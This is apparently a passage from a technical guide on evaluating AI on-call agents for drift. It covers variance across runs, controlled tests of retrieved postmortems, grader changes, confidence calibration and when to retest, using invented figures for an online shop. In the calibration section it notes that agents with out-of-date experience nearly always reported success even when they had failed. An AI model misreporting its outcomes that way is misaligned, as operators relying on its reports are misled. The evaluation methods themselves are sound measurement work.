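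Scores vary more between runs when the test is smaller. The typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points on 500 tasks, which corresponds to about 3.4 points on 100 similar tasks, and 4.7 points for the difference between two runs of that size. The 5-point fall in the shop's no-experience arm could easily be noise. The tester can check by running the agent twice on the old platform. If 12 incidents turn from pass to fail and 11 from fail to pass when nothing has changed, many of the 22 failures after the platform change were probably not caused by it.

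Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Prediction variance comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, and averaging over repeated runs reduces it. Data variance comes from which questions were sampled, so rerunning the same questions can't reduce it. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, but this covers only the prediction variance on a fixed set of tasks. A company that wants to know how its agent will do on future incidents needs to account for both kinds of variance.

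For the shop, suppose that three-quarters of the variance in the 9-point estimate comes from prediction, and that the estimate stays at 9 as the data grow:

| Incidents | Runs of each per cell | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval | Total agent runs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1 | 7.3 | −5 to 23 | 400 |
| 100 | 5 | 4.6 | 0 to 18 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.1 | 1 to 17 | 4,000 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 3.6 | 2 to 16 | – |
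| 400 | 1 | 3.6 | 2 to 16 | 1,600 |

Adding incidents is a better use of computing time than adding runs, but a company with two dozen postmortems a year may only be able to add runs. The three-quarters figure is an assumption. Wang found that prediction variance is usually the larger part when comparing two models on the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, combining pairing with averaging reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. A platform change may have a different effect, since it can ruin the agent's performance on a few incidents and leave the rest unchanged. That would raise the data variance and make repeated runs less useful.

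Repeated runs do not count as extra incidents. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes her own test, in which one configuration led another by 0.054, mostly because of a 0.300 lead on a single task. She ran everything three more times and averaged the repeats for each task, which left five paired observations. The overall lead shrank to 0.0035, with an interval that included zero, and the lead on the single task disappeared.

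Some factors vary between runs rather than between incidents, such as how the software builds the memory index or how well the provider's servers are working that day. They push all 100 results in the same direction, which the coin-toss calculation doesn't allow for. Jarmak cites an experiment in which comparing single scores from two identical systems gave "significant" differences up to 26% of the time, when the nominal false-positive rate was 5%. Repeat runs should therefore use a newly built index and take place on different days.

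### A collapse in one kind of incident

An average can also make a severe local problem look like a mild general one. Suppose 20 of the shop's 100 incidents involve database connections, which the new proxy now handles:

| Incidents solved | Old platform | Current platform |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20 connection incidents, with experience | 17 | 4 |
| 20 connection incidents, without experience | 12 | 8 |
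| 80 other incidents, with experience | 55 | 54 |
| 80 other incidents, without experience | 48 | 47 |

The totals are still 72, 58, 60 and 55, but the agent with experience now solves 20% of connection incidents, down from 85%, and has hardly changed on anything else. The whole 9-point effect comes from connection incidents, where it is 45 percentage points. The agent now does twice as well on these incidents without the experience, even though it still does better with it overall (58 against 55). If the shop removes the experience for connection incidents only, the agent's expected total is 62.

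The effect is also easier to detect here than in the whole set. Of the 15 connection incidents whose result changed with experience, 14 got worse (p ≈ 0.001). Even after allowing for the no-experience arm, the interval for the 45 points excludes zero, though it is very wide, at roughly 9 to 81.

This only works if the tester chooses the class before seeing the results. With ten independent classes and no real effect, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level is about 40%. The list of assumptions behind each learned response is a good source of classes, because it shows in advance which incidents a change should affect.

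Datadog divides its test set by technology, problem type, monitor type and difficulty. Barton describes a new strategy for reasoning about tools. It looked very good on a small subset of cases but made the agent worse overall on the full set, which the company runs every week.

### A planned test of retrieved postmortems

In *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026) ran one of the few controlled tests of whether past incidents help an on-call agent. They kept the platform fixed, so they compared only experience with no experience, but the difficulties they met would also affect a test for drift.

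Their framework, agent-breakage, injects a fault into a Kubernetes cluster, lets an agent respond and scores the result from 0 to 1. Detecting the fault is worth 0.2, diagnosing it 0.3, fixing it 0.3 and causing no new damage 0.2. Before it starts, the agent receives the most similar postmortems from earlier runs, each marked with whether the repair worked. In the control arm, the software replaces the numerical representation of each incident's text with a meaningless one, so no postmortem is similar enough to pass the filter and the agent sees none. Odmark and colleagues argue that showing random postmortems would not be a true control, since irrelevant text also affects an agent.

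Before any run, they wrote down what they would do with each result. If retrieval helped significantly in two of three scenarios, they would continue as planned. If it helped significantly in one and the others leaned the same way, they would release a limited version and postpone further investment. If the pooled effect was null or negative, they would invest in something else. They then ran each scenario 20 times per arm, 120 runs in all:

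| Injected fault | With postmortems | Without | Difference | Significant at 5% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Key missing from a stored secret | 0.863 | 0.805 | +0.058 | Yes |
| Processor limit set too low | 0.682 | 0.592 | +0.091 | No |
| Faulty readiness check | 0.858 | 0.889 | −0.032 | No |
| All three (n = 60 per arm) | 0.801 | 0.762 | +0.039 | No |

Odmark and colleagues treated this as the middle outcome and postponed the investment. The result did not strictly match any of their three descriptions, because one scenario tended in the wrong direction. Such a plan works best if exactly one rule covers each possible result.

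The pooled gain of 0.039 has a 95% interval of about −0.02 to 0.10, so retrieval might be useless or quite valuable. Although n is 60, the sample covers only three faults. The repeats reduce the prediction variance, but we can infer little about the next fault from three.

A second experiment used 360 runs to test whether searching more postmortems helps more. The search covered the 5 nearest postmortems, the 15 nearest or the whole collection, again for three faults with 20 runs per arm. For the missing key, retrieval raised the score significantly at every size, by 0.083 to 0.109, which makes it unlikely that the first significant result was luck. For the processor limit, retrieval lowered the score at every size, but never significantly. Results for the third fault, a failing liveness check, were too noisy to show whether retrieval helped.

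Odmark and colleagues looked at which postmortems the agent received. When the fault was the missing key, most of them described the same fault. When it was the processor limit, most described memory limits in very similar words, and the agent tended to raise the memory limit instead.

The researchers then repeated the processor fault with 40 runs per arm. The original gain of 0.091 became a loss of 0.031, which they attributed to noise, though that may not be the whole explanation. The score with postmortems barely changed between the two tests, from 0.682 to 0.689, while the score without them rose from 0.592 to 0.720, a difference of more than three standard errors. Retrieval can't have caused that rise, because the arm without postmortems didn't use it. The reports on the two tests are dated only four days apart, but something else may have changed in between, such as the model, the cluster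 or the scoring, so each arm needs a control from the same days.

### Three errors the test caught

The database's index for finding similar postmortems sometimes returned three or fewer when it should have returned dozens, and it reported no error. Odmark and colleagues noticed because supposedly identical runs retrieved different material, and they switched to another type of index. In a four-cell comparison, this fault would leave part of the experience arm with little or no experience to draw on, making any effect look smaller. Testers should therefore log what the agent retrieved in every run.

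An earlier analysis of the agent's production record had attributed a 19% improvement to retrieval, but its method was subject to a selection effect. It compared incidents for which the agent had found relevant postmortems with incidents for which it had not, and relevant postmortems exist mainly for faults the agent has handled before. If an agent solves 80% of familiar incidents and 60% of new ones, with or without its memory, this method shows a 20-point benefit even though the memory has no effect. In the controlled test, both arms faced the same faults, and the 3.9-point gain was not significant.

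The same mistake could hide drift. If a company compares recent incidents in which the agent used old experience with those in which it did not, the first group will contain more familiar faults, so the experience could look helpful even while it is doing harm.

The early samples were too small to measure the gains reliably. With three runs per arm, the three original scenarios showed gains of about 0.11, 0.17 and 0.14. With 20 runs, the average gain fell from 0.14 to 0.039. For another fault, a service scaled down to zero copies, the gain was 0.41 with three runs and 0.003 with 40. All three control runs in the three-run test of that fault had happened to run out of time.

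Odmark and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs per arm and describe 40 as enough to distinguish small effects reliably. The claim about 40 runs is optimistic because their scores typically have a standard deviation of about 0.15. With that spread, 40 runs per arm give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.09, and detecting a difference of 0.039 would take about 230 runs per arm.

They also exclude runs in which the test software failed before the agent could act, for example because the fault was never injected. This is sensible, but a tester should report how many runs were excluded from each cell. If the new platform breaks the test software more often on difficult incidents, excluding those runs makes the agent look better than it is.

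### When the model changes

Jarmak points out that when a company rents its model from a provider, the provider's updates cause changes over time that no number of local repeats can remove. She recommends pinning an exact model version, or recording that the provider doesn't offer one. Pinning is necessary but may not be enough, because the software around the model can change while the model's name stays the same, as the faults in Anthropic's servers in 2025 showed.

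Resending an old request and comparing the answers is not a reliable way to detect a model change. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a hosted model with the same random seed, none of four comparable answers matched, while all 34 matched on a server they controlled. The sample is tiny, and the provider may have ignored the seed, but the result shows that a different answer does not necessarily mean a different model.

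A better check is to keep a fixed set of recorded incidents and run the agent on it every week without its experience. Because the platform in a recording cannot drift, a change in the average score larger than the usual variation between runs means that the model, the provider's software or the company's own test software has changed.

For the same reason, the tester shouldn't compare this week's score on the current platform with last year's score on the old one. The tester should run all four cells in random order over the same few days. A change by the provider will then affect them about equally, and much of its effect will cancel out in the difference of differences.

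When a new model arrives, the company can rerun its whole archive. Datadog did so within days of Claude Opus 4.5 becoming available and found that some types of investigation improved while others got worse, though Barton gives no figures. A study of drift should run the new model on both platforms, with and without the old experience. Notes written by one model may work less well for another, and a more capable model may benefit less from them, so the 9 points measured with the old model may not apply to the new one.

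Suppose the shop changes its model and its platform in the same month, and the score falls from 72 to 66. If the old model is still available, the tester can run it on the current platform. A score of 58 would mean that the platform change lowered the score by 14 points and the new model raised it by 8. Without that run, the shop might conclude that the platform change had done little harm. The comparison is impossible once the provider retires the old model, so it is best to make it while both models are available.

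### When the grader changes

A score can also change because of whoever or whatever marks the answers. Many tests use a language model as the grader, and its provider may update it too. Let s be the share of correct diagnoses that the grader accepts and f the share of wrong ones that it accepts:

measured score = accuracy × s + (1 − accuracy) × f

Suppose the agent is right in 58% of cases and the grader accepts 95% of correct diagnoses. If the grader accepts 5% of wrong ones, the measured score is 57.2%. If an update makes the grader accept 20% of wrong ones, the score rises to 63.5%, although the agent hasn't changed.

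Marking all four cells with the same grader removes most of this problem. The lenient grader would still show a drop due to out-of-date experience, but would shrink it from 9 points to 9 × (0.95 − 0.20), or about 7. A grader that errs more in one cell than in the others is a more serious problem. If its instructions or answer key date from before the proxy, it may accept "restart the payment service" as a correct response on the current platform. The grader would then make the same mistake as the agent, and the test would miss the failures it is meant to find.

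Changes in scoring rules can also shift scores. Odmark and colleagues give 35% of the marks for diagnosis to an answer that names a closely related category, such as the effect of a fault instead of its cause. Without this rule, about 17% of runs with correct reasoning had received no marks for diagnosis. Introducing it would raise the average score across all runs with correct reasoning by 0.17 × 0.35 × 0.3, or about 0.018, which is nearly half of the pooled effect of retrieval.

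The tester can detect a change in the grader by keeping a set of old answers that people have marked and having the grader mark them again before each test. The set needs plenty of wrong answers, because graders who pass most answers will often agree by chance. In an example from Jarmak, two graders each pass 90 of 100 answers and agree on 90, including 85 that both pass. They would agree on 82 by chance alone, so Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, is only about 0.44.

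### Finding which part changed

If the tester has kept the old answers and recordings, changing one part at a time can show where a fall came from:

| What to run | What differs between the two scores | What a change points to |
|---|---|---|
| Today's grader on last year's stored answers | The grader | Stricter or more lenient marking |
| Today's model with last year's memory on last year's recordings, marked by today's grader | The model and the software that runs it | A model or provider change |
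| The agent without experience on both platforms | The platform | Incidents that are now harder for any agent |
| The agent with experience on both platforms, minus the change without it | How well the experience fits the platform | Out-of-date experience |

Suppose the shop recorded a score of 75 last year and gets 58 today. Today's grader gives last year's answers 73, so stricter marking accounts for 2 points of the drop. Today's model, with last year's memory and recordings, scores 72, so the change of model accounts for 1 more. Of the remaining 14 points, 5 come from a harder platform and 9 from out-of-date experience. The 2 points for marking are fairly secure because both graders marked the same answers, so the shop can justifiably correct for them. The 1 point for the model is far smaller than the variation between runs, so it doesn't justify blaming the model.

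## Checking whether stated confidence still matches accuracy

The four-cell comparison measures how often the agent is right, but not whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy. That needs a separate test because a company may use stated confidence to decide when the agent can act alone. If accuracy falls while confidence stays the same, the agent will act alone as often as before but make more mistakes.

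The tester should first ask the agent for its confidence, using the same wording every time, such as "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that this diagnosis is correct?" The question should come after the diagnosis and before any repair. The agent's closing report can't replace this number, because agents with out-of-date experience nearly always reported success even when they had failed.

Suppose the online shop lets its agent act alone whenever it states at least 70% confidence. This happens 40 times a month, both before and after the move to the proxy, with a mean confidence of 0.85. The agent's accuracy on these incidents falls from 84% to 63%, so the expected number of wrong actions per month more than doubles:

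before: 40 × (1 − 0.84) = 6.4

after: 40 × (1 − 0.63) = 14.8

The table breaks these invented figures down by confidence. The accuracies are long-run rates, so they don't correspond to whole numbers of incidents in a single month.

| Stated confidence | Incidents per month | Mean confidence | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.70–0.80 | 12 | 0.75 | 74% | 45% |
| 0.80–0.90 | 16 | 0.85 | 84% | 63% |
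| 0.90–1.00 | 12 | 0.95 | 94% | 81% |
| All | 40 | 0.85 | 84% | 63% |

### Measures of calibration

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each confidence band against the band's mean confidence. For a perfectly calibrated agent, every point lies on the diagonal. After the move to the proxy, all three of the shop's points lie below the diagonal, so the agent is overconfident in every band. The usual diagram doesn't show how many incidents each point represents, so the tester should print the count beside each one.

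Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. If band m contains n_m of the n incidents,

ECE = sum over bands of (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − mean confidence_m|

In the example, ECE rises from 0.01 to (12 × 0.30 + 16 × 0.22 + 12 × 0.14) / 40 = 0.22. ECE doesn't indicate whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident, and errors within a band can cancel out. Suppose an agent states 80% confidence in 20 incidents, 10 of which are connection incidents. If it gets 6 of those 10 and all 10 others right, its ECE is zero, although its confidence is too high for connection incidents and too low for the rest. Small samples also inflate ECE. With 40 incidents a month in these three bands, a perfectly calibrated agent would average an ECE of about 0.07 by chance.

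An agent that answered "63%" every time after the move would also have an ECE close to zero, but the shop couldn't use its answers to decide which incidents to give to an engineer.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the diagnosis is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = average of (c − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. Unlike expected calibration error (ECE), the Brier score rewards an agent for distinguishing its right diagnoses from its wrong ones. In a band where the agent always states confidence c and has accuracy a, the average score is (c − a)² + a(1 − a). The first term is the squared calibration error. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the stated confidence matched the accuracy, and it is largest when the agent is right half the time.

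The shop's Brier score rises from 0.13 to 0.27, but miscalibration accounts for only 0.05 of that rise. The rest comes from accuracy moving closer to 50%. A rising Brier score therefore doesn't prove that calibration has got worse.

Discrimination is how well the confidence separates right diagnoses from wrong ones. The tester can measure it with AUC (also called AUROC or the c-statistic), as in the studies of job and disk failures. AUC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong diagnosis in which the right one has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. In the example, AUC is 0.66 both before and after the move, so a tester who checked only AUC would see no change, even though the number of wrong actions more than doubled.

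### Resetting the threshold

The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a correct independent repair saves an engineer 30 minutes, and a wrong one costs 70 minutes of extra work. If p is the probability that the agent is right, letting it act alone pays when

30p > 70(1 − p)

p > 0.70

Before the move, even the lowest confidence band met this condition, with an accuracy of 74%. Afterwards only the top band does, so the shop should raise the threshold on the agent's stated confidence to 0.90:

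| Platform and threshold | Independent actions per month | Expected wrong actions | Engineers' time saved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old platform, 0.70 | 40 | 6.4 | 560 minutes |
| Current platform, 0.70 | 40 | 14.8 | −280 minutes |
| Current platform, 0.90 | 12 | 2.3 | 132 minutes |

In practice, the shop has to estimate these accuracies from a small number of incidents. Suppose the agent gets 25 of 40 right in the first month after the move. If its stated confidence were still accurate, the shop would expect 34, and the chance of 25 or fewer would be below 1 in 1,000. One month is therefore enough to show that the agent is overconfident, but it gives only a rough idea of how accurate the agent now is. For an accuracy of 63%, the approximate 95% interval is

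63% ± 1.96 × √(0.63 × 0.37 / 40) = roughly 48% to 78%

or between 9 and 21 wrong actions a month.

The new threshold is even less certain, because it relies on the 12 incidents in the top band. If the agent gets 10 of them right, the exact 95% interval for its accuracy is 52% to 98%, which is too wide to show whether the agent meets the 70% requirement. With 72 incidents in that band and an accuracy of 81%, the interval would be about 72% to 90%. Collecting that many would take six months of normal operation, and the platform might change again in that time, so replayed incidents are a better source. The tester should also choose the threshold on one set of incidents and check it on another, because the threshold that looks best in a small sample often does so partly by chance.

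After raising the threshold, the shop should keep recording the agent's diagnosis and confidence for the incidents it hands to engineers. Otherwise the shop can't find out whether the lower bands have recovered.

### Calibration drift in medicine

The narrow sense of "calibration drift" comes from medicine, where hospitals use statistical models to estimate a patient's risk of death or complications. In *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018) compared seven types of model that predict death within 30 days of admission to see whether the choice of method affects how quickly calibration deteriorates as the patient population changes.

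Davis and colleagues also built seven models to predict hospital-acquired kidney injury. They used 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested the models on each of the next nine years. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, discrimination stayed at around 0.75, but all the models increasingly overestimated the risk. Over the period, the injury rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, while patients became older and more had a history of cancer or diabetes. Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, covers both outcomes and reports that random forests and neural networks drifted less than regressions.

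A larger error developed in EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports results from 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted a death rate of 5.6%, and the real rate was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and the real rate was 2.8%. This could happen if surgeons took on patients with more risk factors while surgery became safer.

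In *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI systems after deployment, calibration worsened earlier and more than discrimination did. Worse calibration was more closely associated with missing inputs, delayed data and changes in which inputs were available than with changes in patients' demographics or in how common the outcome was. Similar changes to telemetry can mislead an on-call agent.

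Miscalibration doesn't always cause practical harm. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports that calibration shifted in models predicting delirium and sepsis, but an analysis of the resulting decisions found no effect on the models' usefulness. If a patient's estimated risk drifts from 40% to 50% and doctors act on anything above 20%, the decision stays the same.

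The medical results are a good reason for on-call teams to measure calibration separately from discrimination. They don't show how fast an agent will drift, because patients changed gradually over years and a company can replace its connection handling in an afternoon. The shop also has much less data, with 40 incidents a month compared with hospitals' thousands of patients with known outcomes. Discrimination stayed relatively stable in medicine, but it may not for an agent. If the symptom that used to point to the payment service now usually has another cause, the agent may be most confident in the cases it gets wrong.

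### Measuring the confidence of agents

*PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to attach confidence to diagnoses of cloud incidents, and its method doesn't require access to the diagnosing model's internals. In the paper's tests, GPT-4 named the correct root cause in 43.4% of incidents when it could read similar past incidents. Its wrong answers often looked plausible, so engineers needed some indication of which answers to trust.

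PACE-LM has a second copy of GPT-4 evaluate each proposed cause in three steps:

1. The evaluator reads about 15 similar past incidents and judges, several times over, whether they contain enough evidence to diagnose the new one. The share of "yes" answers is the first score.
2. It rates the proposed cause against the same past incidents. The average rating is the second score.
3. The software converts the two scores into a confidence, using the conversion that gave the lowest ECE on 2,000 incidents with known causes.

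The first score was essential. Confidence based only on the ratings was badly miscalibrated, because the evaluator overrated wrong causes and underrated right ones when there was little evidence. But the first score could fail after a platform change, because the shop's 50 old incidents with a full pool would look like plenty of evidence for blaming the payment service. The study also relied on GPT-4 to decide which proposed causes were correct, with a cut-off chosen to match human judgements.

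More recent methods use more of the agent's run. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) calculated 48 features from the probabilities that a model assigned to its own words over a whole run, such as how they changed between steps and how uncertain the first and last steps were. A simple regression turned these features into a confidence score. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, this approach had an ECE of 0.102 and an AUC of 0.706, compared with 0.424 and 0.614 when using only the word probabilities from the last step. The method needs access to word probabilities, which some providers don't disclose.

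The regression's probabilities were less reliable when the tasks changed. A regression trained on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro had an ECE of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, compared with 0.031 for one trained on that exam. The two ranked answers about equally well, with AUCs of 0.645 and 0.644, but the transferred regression's probabilities were too inaccurate to be useful. More varied training data helped in another test. A regression trained on seven sets of tasks had an ECE of 0.118 on an eighth, compared with 0.142 for one trained on the eighth itself.

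#### Training an agent to predict failure

A developer can also train the agent itself to give better estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step how likely it was to complete its current task. The reward was 1 − (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. This reward is highest on average when the agent states its true chance of success. If that chance is 30%, an agent that says 30% receives an average reward of 0.79, and one that says 90% receives 0.43.

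In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, training reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, depending on the reward version. Hathidara acknowledges that much of this reduction came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and mean confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163. An agent that always stated 5.7% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.057 × 0.943 = 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

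The agents learned more than the average success rate. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate was 49% before training and 56–66% afterwards. But the improvement came from recognising which tasks were hard. In ALFWorld, training didn't measurably improve the agents' ability to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, though in a second simulation this ability improved somewhat early in the attempts. Knowledge of which tasks are hard could also go out of date. For example, an agent trained on the shop's old platform would probably learn that full-pool timeouts are easy.

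#### Moving a predictor to another agent

Some companies may use a separate program to predict whether an agent will succeed, and later replace the agent's model. Cao (2026) tested how such a change affects the predictor's calibration in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*. The predictor reads the first part of a coding agent's run and predicts success or failure once it is at least 95% confident. Cao trained it on nine agents at a time and tested it on the tenth.

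Averaged over the ten agents, the predictor's confidence in success was only 2 percentage points too high. For GPT-5 mini, however, it was about 97% confident of success in 235 runs, of which 78% succeeded. For Claude Opus 4.6, its predictions of failure were also overconfident. Both errors persisted when Cao changed the training agents, task selection and confidence threshold.

Cao also applied one predictor to pairs of unseen agents, to rule out differences in training. The typical difference in calibration between the two agents was 2 percentage points for success and 4 for failure, below the 5 points Cao had set in advance as evidence of a widespread problem. Most agents therefore seem to cause little trouble, but a company can't tell from the typical difference whether its own agent is an exception.

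Results from a second benchmark didn't show whether the errors were general. For GPT-5 mini, the predictor's confidence never rose high enough for it to predict success. For Claude Opus 4.6, it predicted failure in 45 runs and was 6 points overconfident, with an interval from −11 to 26. The shop would have the same difficulty telling whether errors in its 40 incidents were general.

These experiments changed the tasks or the agent, and none compared one on-call agent's confidence before and after a platform change. Testing that would require measuring calibration directly in the four-cell comparison.

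### Rescaling the confidence

The simplest repair is to convert the agent's stated confidence into a better number. The usual methods work with the logarithm of the odds, logit(c) = ln[c / (1 − c)]. Temperature scaling, the single-number correction that Guo and colleagues tested, divides it by T, and Platt scaling also allows a shift:

temperature scaling: logit(new c) = logit(c) / T

Platt scaling: logit(new c) = a × logit(c) + b

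The tester chooses T, or a and b, to fit incidents from the current platform with known answers. With the shop's figures, the results are:

| Stated confidence | Accuracy now | Temperature scaling, T = 2 | Platt scaling, a = 0.9, b = −1.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.75 | 45% | 63% | 47% |
| 0.85 | 63% | 70% | 61% |
| 0.95 | 81% | 81% | 82% |

Temperature scaling can't correct the lowest band, because a confidence above 50% stays above 50% however large T is. This probably explains why, in Zhang and colleagues' *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, temperature scaling reduced ECE only from 0.686 to 0.436 on Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent was usually wrong. Platt scaling works well for the shop. It corrects a stated confidence of about 0.90 to 0.70, and 0.90 is also the threshold that the accuracies in the first table suggested.

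Rescaling can't restore lost discrimination, though, because it keeps the incidents in the same order of confidence. If the agent was more confident in a wrong diagnosis than in a right one, it will still be more confident in the wrong one. (A negative a is the exception, because it reverses the whole order.) On GPQA, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.424 to 0.139 but left AUC almost unchanged, at 0.610 compared with 0.614 before.

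Suppose that after the move to the proxy, the agent states 90% confidence in 30 full-pool incidents and is right in 6. Rescaling can turn every 90% into 20%, which is calibrated because it matches the agent's accuracy on those incidents. The shop would then stop the agent from acting alone on all 30, including the 6 it had right. To tell those 6 from the other 24, the agent needs information it wasn't using, such as whether logins are timing out too.

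#### Correcting for a changed mix

When only the mix of causes has changed, the tester can use Bayes' rule, as in the earlier checkout example, instead of fitting a new curve. In terms of log odds, with π as the share of incidents that have a given cause, the correction is:

logit(new p) = logit(old p) + ln{[π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]}

Cao applied the same correction to the predictor of success and failure, using each agent's overall success rate as π. The average overconfidence in failure fell from 0.106 to 0.042, so differences in success rates explained more than half of it. But the overconfidence in GPT-5 mini's success fell only from 0.186 to 0.142. Cao calculated the success rates from the same runs used in the test, whereas a company would have to estimate them from recent incidents with confirmed outcomes.

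### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control chooses a threshold that keeps the expected rate of a specified failure below a limit. It does not correct individual probabilities. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) adapted it to agents that retrieve documents and use tools.

Their method gives each step of a run a risk score between 0 and 1 and combines the scores as

risk of the run = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − s_T)

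Two steps with risks of 0.1 and 0.2 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. Scoring every step matters because a final answer can look fine even though the agent retrieved the wrong document. The system accepts a run if its risk is at or below a threshold λ, and otherwise intervenes, for example by passing the case to a person. Given n earlier runs with known outcomes and a limit α, the method picks the highest λ for which

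(1 + number of accepted runs that failed) / (n + 1) ≤ α

To keep the expected rate of accepted failures among new runs at or below 8%, the system can have accepted at most 7 failures in 100 earlier runs. This guarantee holds even if the risk scores are poorly calibrated. However, it requires the old and new runs to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference, and a platform change breaks that condition.

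The limit also applies to accepted failures as a share of all runs. If the shop's agent acts alone in 20 of 100 incidents and gets 7 wrong, it meets the 8% limit, although 35% of its independent actions are wrong. In Opoku and Banahene's live test, which made retrieval and tool use harder partway through, the rate of accepted failures was 5.5%, below the 8% limit. But the system intervened in 86.4% of the harder tasks and accepted the other 13.6%, so about 40% of the accepted runs must have failed (0.055 / 0.136). The agent was a simple program that used no commercial language model.

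#### What survives a platform change

For use after a change, Opoku and Banahene give more weight to earlier runs that resemble the current ones and prove a weaker guarantee. With a chosen probability, such as 95%,

expected rate of accepted failures ≤ α + L × W

W measures how different the current runs look from the weighted earlier ones, and L limits how much the failure rate can change for a given difference in appearance. The guarantee therefore assumes that similar-looking runs fail about equally often. Like a drift monitor that checks only inputs, it fails if the proxy changes the cause of the timeouts but not the telemetry. W is then zero, so the bound stays at α while the failure rate rises. Opoku and Banahene acknowledge that the bound is less useful when the features miss an important source of failure.

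The weaker guarantee also needs a lot of data. The method has to leave a safety margin of

√[ln(m / δ) / (2 × n_eff)]

where m is the number of thresholds it considers, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and n_eff is the effective number of earlier runs. If only 10 of 100 runs resemble the current ones and the method weights those 10 equally, n_eff is 10. With 20 possible thresholds, a 5% chance of failure and 40 effective runs, the margin is 0.27. The shop's limit is only 0.08, so no threshold can qualify, and it would need about 470 effective runs before one could. Opoku and Banahene recommend collecting new runs or handing over more cases when the evidence is this thin.

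## Deciding when to retest and how to update the agent

A replay only shows how well the agent works on the platform as it was on the day of the test. A company therefore needs a rule for when to retest and a way to correct any outdated experience the test reveals.

### What can trigger a retest

The simplest approach is to retest on a fixed schedule, as Datadog does by running its full test set every week. If the online shop tests once a month, a platform change goes untested for half a month on average. After the move to the proxy, the checkout agent's wrong independent actions rose from 6.4 to 14.8 per month, so a half-month delay would mean about four extra wrong actions. Weekly tests would reduce this to about one, but most of them would cover a week in which nothing relevant changed. Elapsed time is also a poor guide to how much has changed. In the Google job data, according to *On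 the Model Update Strategies for Supervised Learning in AIOps Solutions*, failure rates differed substantially between days 18 and 19 but hardly at all between days 1 and 26.

A better trigger is a platform change that affects something the agent's experience depends on. The shop knows about its own releases in advance, so it can retest before the first incident. Picking out the changes that matter is difficult. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillGuard, a program that does this for written skills. It lists the packages, addresses, settings and other outside facts that appear in a skill, and a language model marks each one as operational or incidental. For example, a version number is operational in a line that sets which version to install, but incidental in a comment. SkillGuard reports a problem only when an operational fact changes.

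SkillGuard raised no false alarms when Fan and colleagues tested it on 599 control cases in which nothing relevant had changed. Automated checks that did not separate operational facts from incidental ones had a false-alarm rate of 40%. With the best of five language models, SkillGuard caught 76% of harmful changes, although in that test it was given a list of what had changed. When it had to find changes on its own in 49 real skills, 86% of its alarms were correct by a conservative count.

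SkillGuard would probably miss the shop's proxy, because the assumption that only the payment service uses the pool isn't written in the checkout skill. An engineer has to add it to the list by hand. The shop also needs to track its suppliers' changes, since Clerk's trouble began with an automatic upgrade by its cloud provider.

A rise in human corrections can reveal problems that nobody listed, but only after the agent has made mistakes. The shop can decide how large a rise matters with the Drift Detection Method (DDM), one of the detectors in the 2023 study of update strategies. Let p be the share of wrong answers in the latest period, n the number of cases, and s = √(p(1 − p)/n). DDM raises an alarm when

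p + s ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

where p_min and s_min come from the best period so far. If the agent got 6 of 40 incidents wrong in its best month, the alarm sounds when it gets 11 of 40 wrong. With a constant error rate of 15%, this would happen by chance in about 3% of months. False alarms will be somewhat more common in practice, because the best month was probably a lucky one.

Because engineers don't correct every mistake, one of them should also review a random sample of the incidents the agent closed alone.

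### A detector that needs no labels

McUDI, the input-only drift monitor by Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues, works in three steps:

1. It ranks the model's inputs by how much each contributes to the predictions, and keeps those with above-average importance. For the disk data this left about 7 of 19 inputs, and for the job data about 9 of 15.
2. It compares the distribution of these inputs in the training data with their distribution in the newest data, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.
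3. It raises an alarm if a difference that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

For a single input, the test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max over x of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

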